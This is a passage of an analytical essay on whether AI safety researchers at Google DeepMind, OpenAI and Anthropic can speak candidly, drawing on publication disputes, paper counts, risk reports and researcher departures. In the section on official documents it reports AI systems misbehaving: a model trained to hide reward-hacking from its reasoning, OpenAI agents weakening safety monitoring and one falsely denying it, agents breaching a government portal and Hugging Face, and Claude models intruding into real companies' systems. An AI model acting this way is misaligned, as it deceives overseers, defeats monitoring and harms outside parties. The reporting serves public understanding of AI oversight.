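The newspaper's sources also said that DeepMind had withheld work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind did not want to appear hostile. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have been glad to publish that work. Withholding it for that reason fits Neel Nanda's description of a large firm whose approvers want to avoid trouble of any kind.

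DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. None of the published complaints concerned warnings of catastrophe, and in the same month the company released its 145-page paper on AGI safety, which discussed permanent harm to humanity. Google's reviewers apparently objected less to such warnings than to results that placed Gemini behind a competitor.

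That is a problem for the embedded-team argument. Google has invested heavily in Gemini, so researchers who test it for faults are testing a product the company badly wants to sell, however small their team is.

Some researchers left over the rules. One told the newspaper that being unable to publish was "a career killer". Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff through public information, found that DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder pointed out that the decline in hiring relative to departures coincided with the stricter rules. It also coincided with very large pay offers from competitors and a shift from open-ended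 science to improving Gemini. The figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff.

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became its chairman. There seem to be no reports of whether the publication rules have changed since.

### OpenAI's economists

WIRED's December 2025 report on OpenAI concerned economists rather than safety researchers. Four people close to the situation said the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two departures, including that of Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. His farewell message described a growing tension between rigorous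 analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm. He declined to comment to WIRED, so the wording comes from people who knew of the message. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already answered Cunningham at more length in an internal memo. Kwon wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but should also "build the solutions" because it was the leading firm putting AI into the world.

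As a general ambition this is hard to fault. As a condition for publishing, it would hold back the findings the public most needs, because the worst problems are often the ones nobody has solved. There is some evidence that it became a condition. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the MATS trainee that publishing a problem was much harder without a solution to go with it. In spring 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in The New York Times that anonymous sources had described the same rule. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises her article. Her sources said that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

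- AI's effects on the environment
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT steers people's choice of career
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun on the record that he wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics", which was not a denial. These accounts may share unnamed sources, so they don't necessarily confirm each other independently. But they are consistent with the reporting line. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company's chief economist reports to Lehane, so the economists answered to the executive responsible for OpenAI's political standing.

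OpenAI's safety researchers gave the MATS trainee more mixed accounts. Leo Gao, who works there, had written that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk, though he warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who used to work on its safety team, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to work on controlling superintelligent AI and later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

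Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, explained these limits in a way close to the attribution argument. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he said he was leaving partly to publish more freely. He wrote that OpenAI had become "so high-profile, and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. So outside attention seems to make review heavier. But OpenAI owed its profile mainly to ChatGPT, and a company can attract that much attention without basing its image on safety.

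### Anthropic's smaller paper trail

There seems to have been no press investigation of Anthropic comparable to those by the Financial Times and WIRED. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic is younger than its rivals and such reporting depends on finding disgruntled people.

Anthropic's own researchers describe its review of publications favourably, but the evidence is limited. In late 2023, a prominent member of staff told the future MATS trainee that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though some work stayed internal. Another senior researcher said more recently that staff were "generally very free to publish things" and mostly weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both were unnamed and still worked at Anthropic. The trainee cites former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, but none from Anthropic.

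Anthropic's publications give some support to their account. Saunders mentions a paper from January 2026 about people who let Claude make personal decisions for them and regretted it. In a separate experiment, junior engineers who used Anthropic's coding tool didn't finish their tasks much faster and understood the work less. OpenAI reportedly dropped a similar project on how its chatbot steers people's careers. The engineering result is the stronger evidence of candour, because Anthropic sells that tool to employers who hope for faster work.

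Saunders adds that Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad results, so these papers may have helped it more than they hurt. The company is also selective about what it publishes; an internal employee survey became public through a leak in April 2026.

A reputation for safety could even give a company a reason to publish less. If customers pay extra for the safest model, the company benefits from keeping its safety methods from competitors. The MATS trainee calls this "safety hoarding" and cites a 2025 study of self-driving cars, in which people at the companies described crash data as a competitive advantage. There is no evidence that Anthropic hoards its methods, and it has published several of its best-known ones. Still, the incentive would affect useful techniques rather than embarrassing findings, so a lab could be open about its safety problems while keeping its solutions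 secret.

### What the counts of papers contain

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues published a count of 80 papers, a total that depended heavily on their method. They searched the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used keywords to search an online archive for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They then assigned each paper to one of 11 approaches to safety. An early version missed relevant papers because of an error in their code, which they later corrected.

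Two of the 11 approaches had no papers. One was the study of risks from AI systems interacting with each other. The other was control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it had aims its developer never intended. The gaps could mean that the companies avoided alarming subjects, though control was a new field in 2024 and Google's latest safety report has a section on it.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. Such work made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so companies don't neglect safety research as a whole.

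The choice of subjects is more revealing. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for areas where AI products could do harm or expose their makers to lawsuits. The figures below split the credit for each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
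| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publishing what could hurt sales or invite regulation. The rows on misinformation and medicine fit that suspicion, though the numbers are small and universities' medical schools could also explain the medicine row. The last row doesn't fit, because the companies wrote about invented facts far more than their overall output would predict, even though these errors embarrass every chatbot developer. Companies may be willing to discuss a fault that they expect to fix and that customers have already noticed.

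Strauss and colleagues counted 969 papers from Google, including DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. These cover all generative AI, not just safety. Based on the most recent staff totals, Anthropic has about 12 papers per thousand employees and OpenAI about 14. Google has fewer than 10 per thousand if all of Alphabet's staff are counted, but well over 100 if only Google DeepMind's are, so it can rank first or last. The counting methods also differed: Strauss and colleagues included every research post on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but found Google's papers by searching a database for keywords. The staff totals date from a year or more after the last papers, and Anthropic in particular grew enormously in that time.

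Changes within one company are easier to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They connect the drop with the Financial Times account and the lab's move towards products. Their data end just before that account appeared, and there seems to be no similar count since. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* still described companies keeping private the sort of research they might once have shared.

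### Damaging findings in official documents

Laws, voluntary promises or the company's own policies call for system cards and risk reports, so managers have less freedom to withhold them than to withhold papers. These documents are evidence of company transparency rather than individual candour. An admission also does a company less harm if outsiders have already revealed the problem or soon will.

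Google had a poor record of disclosing risks in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document on the model's risks, although it had promised governments at a summit in Seoul the year before that it would disclose such information (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release. The document came out weeks late, and one expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). This gave safety-minded customers a clear reason to choose another company, but Google seems to have suffered little for it.

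Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is far more thorough. It covers misuse, manipulation, loss of control and cheating by the model, and has sections on tests by independent outsiders. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed the accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

The report's most awkward result concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run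 without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

So the penalty had taught the model to stop talking about cheating. That should worry anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and no outsider seems to have known about the run before Google described it. The admission is specific and useful, but it does Google little harm because the run was small and formed no part of any model on sale. Google could also cite the result as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

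Cheng's example of a weakness that Google did not report is Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusual ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions. The benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model, so the omission may have been innocent.

OpenAI's disclosures were more damaging because they described systems that had affected outsiders. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. In one, an agent breached an Australian government health-data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The owner of a breached system could have discovered and publicised the intrusion itself, so OpenAI had a strong reason to disclose such cases first.

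Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are better evidence of openness. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. Nobody outside the company seems to have been affected. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News, an uncomfortable admission for a company to make about its monitoring. This seems to conflict with Lehane's reported rule that OpenAI never publishes a problem before it has a solution, though the rule may apply mainly to economic and social research.

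Anthropic made similar admissions in September 2026, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation but were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had still behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. As with OpenAI, the victims could have revealed the break-ins, but Anthropic chose to criticise its models when it could have blamed only the faulty set-up.

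### The risk report that METR could check

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a closer look, because an outside group saw a version the public did not. The public version is 186 pages long and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of it, explains that the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to stop people using its models for chemical or biological weapons.

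By the tests for candour, the gap in the filters is probably the most damaging admission in any of these documents. The gap was in a safeguard on a product people were using, it lasted almost a year, and outsiders don't seem to have found it first. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to, provided it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

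METR found that Anthropic had left out important information about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the overall speed-up might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

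Anthropic's sentence was literally defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would have given a reader a calmer impression than the company's own staff had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold in its own policy. Five days later, the company stated in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on anything it had observed.

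METR had already made a related complaint in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report. It objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. It also doubted how far Anthropic could rely on surveys of its own staff.

Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted more than half of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that wants the AI race to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was free to publish its main conclusions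 and disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic had even more power over an earlier review of the section on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so Anthropic had less to protect.

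This criticism makes Anthropic look worse than Google partly because Anthropic let outsiders examine its evidence. Google concluded in its October report that AI has not significantly accelerated its research and development from end to end. That may well be true, but no outside group seems to have compared a public and a private version of the evidence. Google has accepted some scrutiny of this kind by taking part, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR noted that, with a few marked exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

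Anthropic's staff can be franker than the company is in even its fullest documents. In September, Evan Hubinger stated outright that the company had no plan for superintelligence. In November, Cheng noticed that Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of its highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment. A careful reader might have inferred from this omission that the company had no such plan.

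### Independent transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and how those models are built and used. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, against an average of about 41 for the 13 companies covered. The scores predate the 2026 documents, and many of the questions cover topics, such as training data, that have little to do with admitting danger.

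Anthropic scored only five points higher than Google, though its public image rests much more on safety. IBM came first by a wide margin, with 95. It is much larger than Anthropic, and hardly anyone thinks of it as a safety lab.

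## What departing researchers say that they did not say before

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whose organisation gets worse can object and try to change it, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. People who have somewhere better to go tend to leave early, while loyalty keeps others inside and arguing for longer. Leaving doesn't let people escape a product that affects everyone. A researcher who leaves an AI company, unlike a customer who stops buying bad bread, still has to live with whatever the company's models do. Hirschman expected people in that position to keep pressing for change from outside.

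His terms suggest a test of candour. If researchers say much more about a company's risks after leaving than they did before, they probably held back while they worked there. The embedded-team hypothesis predicts a smaller increase at Google than at Anthropic, because Google's researchers supposedly had less reason to hold back.

A jump in criticism after a researcher leaves can have other causes. The researcher's views may have changed, in which case the earlier silence was honest. Journalists will also report an opinion in a resignation letter that they would ignore in a conference talk. People who leave over safety are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, so their warnings are a poor guide to what those colleagues privately think. Some people who leave have a grudge, or a new employer that benefits from alarm. The most useful cases are therefore those with a record of what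 the person believed before leaving, or of what colleagues who stayed were saying at the same time.

The table covers ten of the best-known departures. It omits Jacob Coxon, who did not work on safety.

| Who | Role and departure | In public before | In public after | Reason given | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, December 2020 | Research on biased AI; outspoken about the industry | Said Google had censored her and fired her | Says Google fired her | Said she had resigned and the paper fell short |
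| Margaret Mitchell | Co-lead of the same team, February 2021 | Criticised Google's treatment of Gebru | More of the same | Google dismissed her | Said she broke conduct and security rules |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Senior researcher at Google, May 2023 | Called extinction from AI "not inconceivable" | Frequent, detailed warnings | To speak without weighing the effect on Google | Thanked him and said it was committed to responsible AI |
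| Jan Leike | Head of alignment at OpenAI, May 2024 | Optimistic about OpenAI's methods | Said products had taken priority over safety | Long disagreement over priorities | Sam Altman agreed there was much more to do |
| Miles Brundage | Adviser on AGI readiness at OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy research | Said no leading lab was ready for AGI | Independence and freedom to publish | Praised his plans and offered support |
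| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic, February 2026 | Research on harm from chatbots | Said the world was in peril | Nothing specific | Thanked him and noted he was not head of safety |
| Alexander Turner | Research scientist at Google DeepMind, mid-2026 | Signed a court brief backing Anthropic | Detailed account of executives' conduct | Google's Pentagon deal | None known |
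| Bilal Chughtai | Safety research engineer at Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Technical papers | Said AI could kill everyone | To help more people work on the risk | Did not immediately comment |
| Josh Engels | AGI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Technical research | Warned of immense harm within five years | The high stakes | None known |
| David Robinson | Led OpenAI's safety reports, by October 2026 | Reports in the company's name | Called OpenAI's culture broken | Too little care between launches | Said it keeps strengthening its practices |

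### Two warnings from Google DeepMind

Chughtai wrote on 14 September 2026, within a week of Coxon speaking, that "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all". He had left Google DeepMind in July, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). If his job had been the only thing keeping him quiet, he could have spoken then. The sudden public interest in September explains the timing better, although he may also have wanted to settle into new work first. 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that he was still optimistic that AI could turn out safely and had joined BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety.

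He may also have become more pessimistic around the time he left. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that he called the pace of progress since early 2022 staggering and gave the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as his example of the danger. That attack took place in July, the month he left.

Engels posted his own warning three weeks after leaving DeepMind. He had moved to METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that companies wanted to use AI to build more and more capable AI, and that nobody knew how to make their systems safe enough for that. Hindustan Times quoted his strongest phrase in the headline of *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). He also said that he had enjoyed working at DeepMind and that his decision surprised some of his friends and family. According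 to Kanchwala, he plans to study how models become misaligned during training and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

Neither man seems to have criticised a particular Google model or decision. Chughtai's main example was a competitor's accident, and Engels described failures across the industry. It isn't known whether either man's contract included the lifetime ban on criticising Google, but these posts would probably not have broken it. The posts are alarming but would do Google little direct harm, so they do less well on the tests for candour than their tone suggests.

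Even so, they are a problem for the embedded-team hypothesis. Chughtai's central sentence is nearly the same as one Evan Hubinger had posted a few days earlier, and both use the word "earnestly". Hubinger was still at Anthropic, but Chughtai had already left Google, and none of his former colleagues there seems to have publicly said the same. Perhaps none of them believed it, since people who think their employer is helping to build something lethal have a good reason to leave.

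### A campaign that stayed inside Google

Turner is a better test because he documented what he thought while he still worked at Google. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the several months he spent trying to change the company's dealings with the US government. He began with its cloud sales to immigration agencies, after federal officers shot and killed two people in January. When the Pentagon started pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, he shifted to trying to stop a deal that would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

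He used almost every internal route available. He emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none replied. He posted his objections in a DeepMind discussion channel, where one message got more than 125 heart emoji, and privately approached the people who had reacted. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. During his holidays he wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an oversight body. Demis Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their own staff, and he never learned whether anyone had evaluated it. Senior managers assured him that Google would not sign such a deal, but in late April newspapers reported that it had.

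Throughout the campaign, Turner refused to talk to the media, even off the record. His main public act was to join 17 others from DeepMind in signing a court brief that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. After leaving, he published dates, emails and names. He wrote that Hassabis had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI principles in 2025 and had later said that nothing about the principles had changed. He also argued that the deal made a catastrophe more likely. Google's safety plans rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, but a sealed military data centre would by default have no trained staff to do this.

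Turner's essay is specific and signed, and it damages his former employer. His views hadn't changed much, since the emails and internal posts date from February and March. So he had held back in public, and he says this was because he wanted change from the inside and wanted to do right by people like Dean. Nanda explains his own restraint similarly. Turner mentions being scared at times, but he does not report that anyone threatened or punished him for the internal posts. He also admits that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

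The Pentagon's demands led to a similar resignation at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics, left in March over the company's own military deal. According to NPR (2026), she said that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", but expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team. OpenAI replied that the deal ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski was much gentler about her former bosses than Turner was about his, but unlike him, she had not spent months sending them proposals.

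### Hinton, Gebru and Mitchell

Hinton is the most famous person to have left Google to speak about AI risk, but his case is mixed evidence that leaving makes researchers more candid. He was 75 when he left and had worked there part-time for a decade. He had recently stopped believing that machines were 30 to 50 years or more from overtaking people. He had also begun to warn people before he left. He told CBS in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, but few people noticed until his resignation made the front page of The New York Times in May.

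Changed views and greater attention therefore explain much of the jump. But Hinton said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how it affected Google. If the most eminent AI scientist at a vast company felt he had to consider that, a junior researcher probably would too. When he left, he also said that Google had acted very responsibly. His sharper criticism came in 2025, in response to a new decision by Google. In an interview that Turner quotes, he said he was "very disappointed" that the company had dropped its promise about military AI.

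Gebru and Mitchell led a small team in Google's research division that studied the social harms of AI. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They argued that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and produce fluent writing that can mislead readers. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says it fired her.

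Mitchell then used a script to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her a month later, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

Gebru's case is the strongest counterexample to the embedded-team hypothesis, because almost every condition that should protect a researcher under that hypothesis was present. Few people outside the field followed language models in 2020. Readers would not have taken an academic paper with authors from several institutions as Google's position, and advertisers had no reason to care about it. Any loss on Gebru's own shares would have been trivial. The only large term in the cost formula was punishment by the employer, which was severe. Managers acted before publication, when hardly anyone outside the company knew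 the paper existed. The dispute then made it famous, and thousands of Google employees and academics signed a protest letter.

Gebru and Mitchell had been outspoken while employed, so they had little to reveal after they left. Someone who only compared what they said before and after leaving would conclude that Google's ethics researchers were free to speak, even though the company had just forced out both of the team's leaders.

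The case is limited evidence about today's safety team. Gebru had also sent colleagues an angry email about Google's record on diversity, and managers cited it as a reason for making her leave at once, so the paper was not the only cause. The case is also nearly six years old, and there seem to be no reports of similar dismissals from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. It disproves the claim that being small and obscure is enough to protect a team, but it can't show how often Google would do the same.

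### What OpenAI's leavers revealed

OpenAI has lost many safety leaders (Gizmodo), and Leike's departure is the clearest sign that one of them had held back a view. In 2022 he published an essay on why he was optimistic about OpenAI's approach to alignment. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", but the public learned of this only when he left. His earlier essay may still have been sincere, because a researcher can be hopeful about a method and unhappy about the resources for it. He joined Anthropic soon after resigning, so he stood to benefit if OpenAI looked careless.

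Brundage held back much less. Two days before his last day at work, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. He had already told executives and the board where he thought the gaps were, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find his verdict controversial. A company's staff and bosses may therefore privately agree on something alarming that neither announces. Brundage also thought people dismiss the industry's urgent claims about AI as hype. A person who believes that has a reason to save a warning until after leaving, even if the employer would have allowed it sooner.

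Brundage left on friendly terms. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Altman commented on drafts of the resignation post, and that OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because it might weaken his independence or make people doubt it. A company can therefore influence what former employees say even without a contract. Meyer also points out that Brundage's job had been shrinking as OpenAI hired senior policy staff, and suggests that losing his economics team may have finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage did not say so himself.

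David Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October 2026 he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted them to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with enough backup systems that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He argued that new rules and laws would not be enough because the problem was the culture. Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* that Robinson told NPR a week later that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

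His essay differs greatly from his reports, but his job explains part of the difference. Nobody would expect the lead writer of a company's system cards to say in them that its culture is broken. Recent events may also have changed his mind, since he cited the attack on Hugging Face. Still, his essay raises a doubt about system cards, because a company can publish a dozen of them while the person in charge of them thinks the company is working too fast to be safe.

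Other departing researchers said very little. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year, mostly through people "individually giving up". John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that month, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. He said his decision was not due to a lack of support for alignment research there.

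A researcher's silence after leaving is weak evidence that they had nothing damaging to say. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team with Leike and left in the same week. Nolan (2025) reported that eight months later Sutskever had still not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. Yet in 2023 he had written a long memo for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The public learned of its contents in late 2025, from his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

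Even the researchers who spoke out after leaving mostly described priorities and culture. According to Meyer, unnamed sources provided one of the more concrete facts to emerge in 2024, that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the *Right to Warn* letter because its signers called the company reckless but gave few details. Because confidentiality duties continue after researchers leave, comparing what they say before and after leaving will tend to underestimate how much they had kept back.

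### Anthropic's vague farewell

Sharma is the best-known safety researcher to leave Anthropic with a warning. In February 2026 he posted his letter to colleagues, in which he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls the letter cryptic and notes that he didn't say why he was leaving.

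The second remark in Sharma's letter could be a serious accusation against Anthropic or a comment on working life. He named no decision, product or person, so the letter does poorly on the tests for candour. A few weeks earlier he had been the lead author of Anthropic's paper on people who regretted letting Claude decide things for them, which reported a specific finding about a product his employer sells. Sharma was therefore less candid in his resignation than in his research.

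His colleagues who stayed were also fairly gloomy. In a New Yorker profile published the same week, an Anthropic researcher admitted to often wondering whether "maybe we should just stop", according to Tech Brew (2026). In September, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at the company, said about as much as Coxon did after resigning. Researchers who left Anthropic don't seem to have gone much further in their general warnings about AI than those who stayed. Criticism of managers is harder to compare, because current staff have mostly given it anonymously and Sharma barely gave any.

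### Warnings per hundred safety staff

A rate should give a fairer comparison than a list of famous names. The one below counts people who worked on safety, left between January and October 2026, and publicly warned about AI or their company under their own names, then divides by the company's safety headcount. The low headcount estimate for OpenAI is Kokotajlo's figure of 16, which is two years old and covers only AGI safety. The other headcounts are the estimates used earlier to compare the companies' safety shares.

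| Company | Leavers who warned | Low headcount | Rate per 100 | High headcount | Rate per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 30 | 10.0 | 90 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 16 | 6.3 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 80 | 1.3 | 140 | 0.7 |

OpenAI can rank first, second or third, depending on which headcounts are used. It ranks above Google if Kokotajlo's narrow count is right for OpenAI and the high count is right for Google, and below Anthropic if all 200 of OpenAI's safety staff are counted. Google ranks above Anthropic throughout the table, but only because Google's headcount covers just its core safety teams, while Anthropic's may include policy and moderation staff. If Google had 240 safety staff by that broader definition, its rate would equal Anthropic's with 80 staff. A count of 240 is quite possible, given how many teams at Google now work on severe risks.

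The numerators are just as uncertain. Turner mostly protested about military contracts, and leaving him out reduces Google's rates by a third. Entrepreneur reports that the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February with an essay about its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Counting her essay as a safety warning would double OpenAI's rate. By chance alone, a company that averages one departure with a safety warning per year would have none in about a third of years, and three or more in about one year in twelve.

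The main problem is that the rate combines how many people leave with how many of the leavers speak, and more accurate counts would not solve it. Suppose 20 of one lab's 100 safety researchers leave in a year and two of them issue warnings. At another lab of the same size, only two leave, and both issue warnings. Both labs have a rate of two per hundred, but nine in ten of the first lab's leavers kept quiet and none of the second's did.

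A high rate of researchers speaking out after they leave could come from a company where people stay silent until they resign, or from one where they were already outspoken. A low rate might mean that staff are content, that they can object effectively from inside, that they fear a lawsuit after leaving, or that they have joined a competitor that would prefer they not discuss the dangers of its main product. The rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

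Comparing leavers with colleagues who stayed is more informative. In September 2026, the two groups seemed to differ little on the risk of extinction at Anthropic and more at Google, the reverse of what the embedded-team hypothesis predicts. But that comparison rests on a handful of social media posts, and Hirschman's theory offers an explanation that has little to do with fear of the employer. A worried researcher at Google or OpenAI can move to Anthropic for similar work, high pay and a company that talks more about safety. A researcher disappointed with Anthropic has no obvious equivalent, and would usually have to give up working on the most advanced models. Anthropic's researchers may therefore object more from inside, even if they are no freer to do so than Google's.

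## What research on ethics and compliance offices shows

Large companies employed people to deliver unwelcome news long before any had an AI safety team. Banks have risk managers, who try to limit how much the bank could lose, and most big firms have ethics or compliance officers, who try to keep staff within the law and the firm's own rules. Management researchers have studied these internal oversight teams for decades. Their work helps in judging whether a team's size matters or only its standing, since three AI companies are too small a sample to settle this. Standing means the rank of the person the team reports to, its access to the board of directors, its pay compared with that of the people it checks, and how hard it is to dismiss its head.

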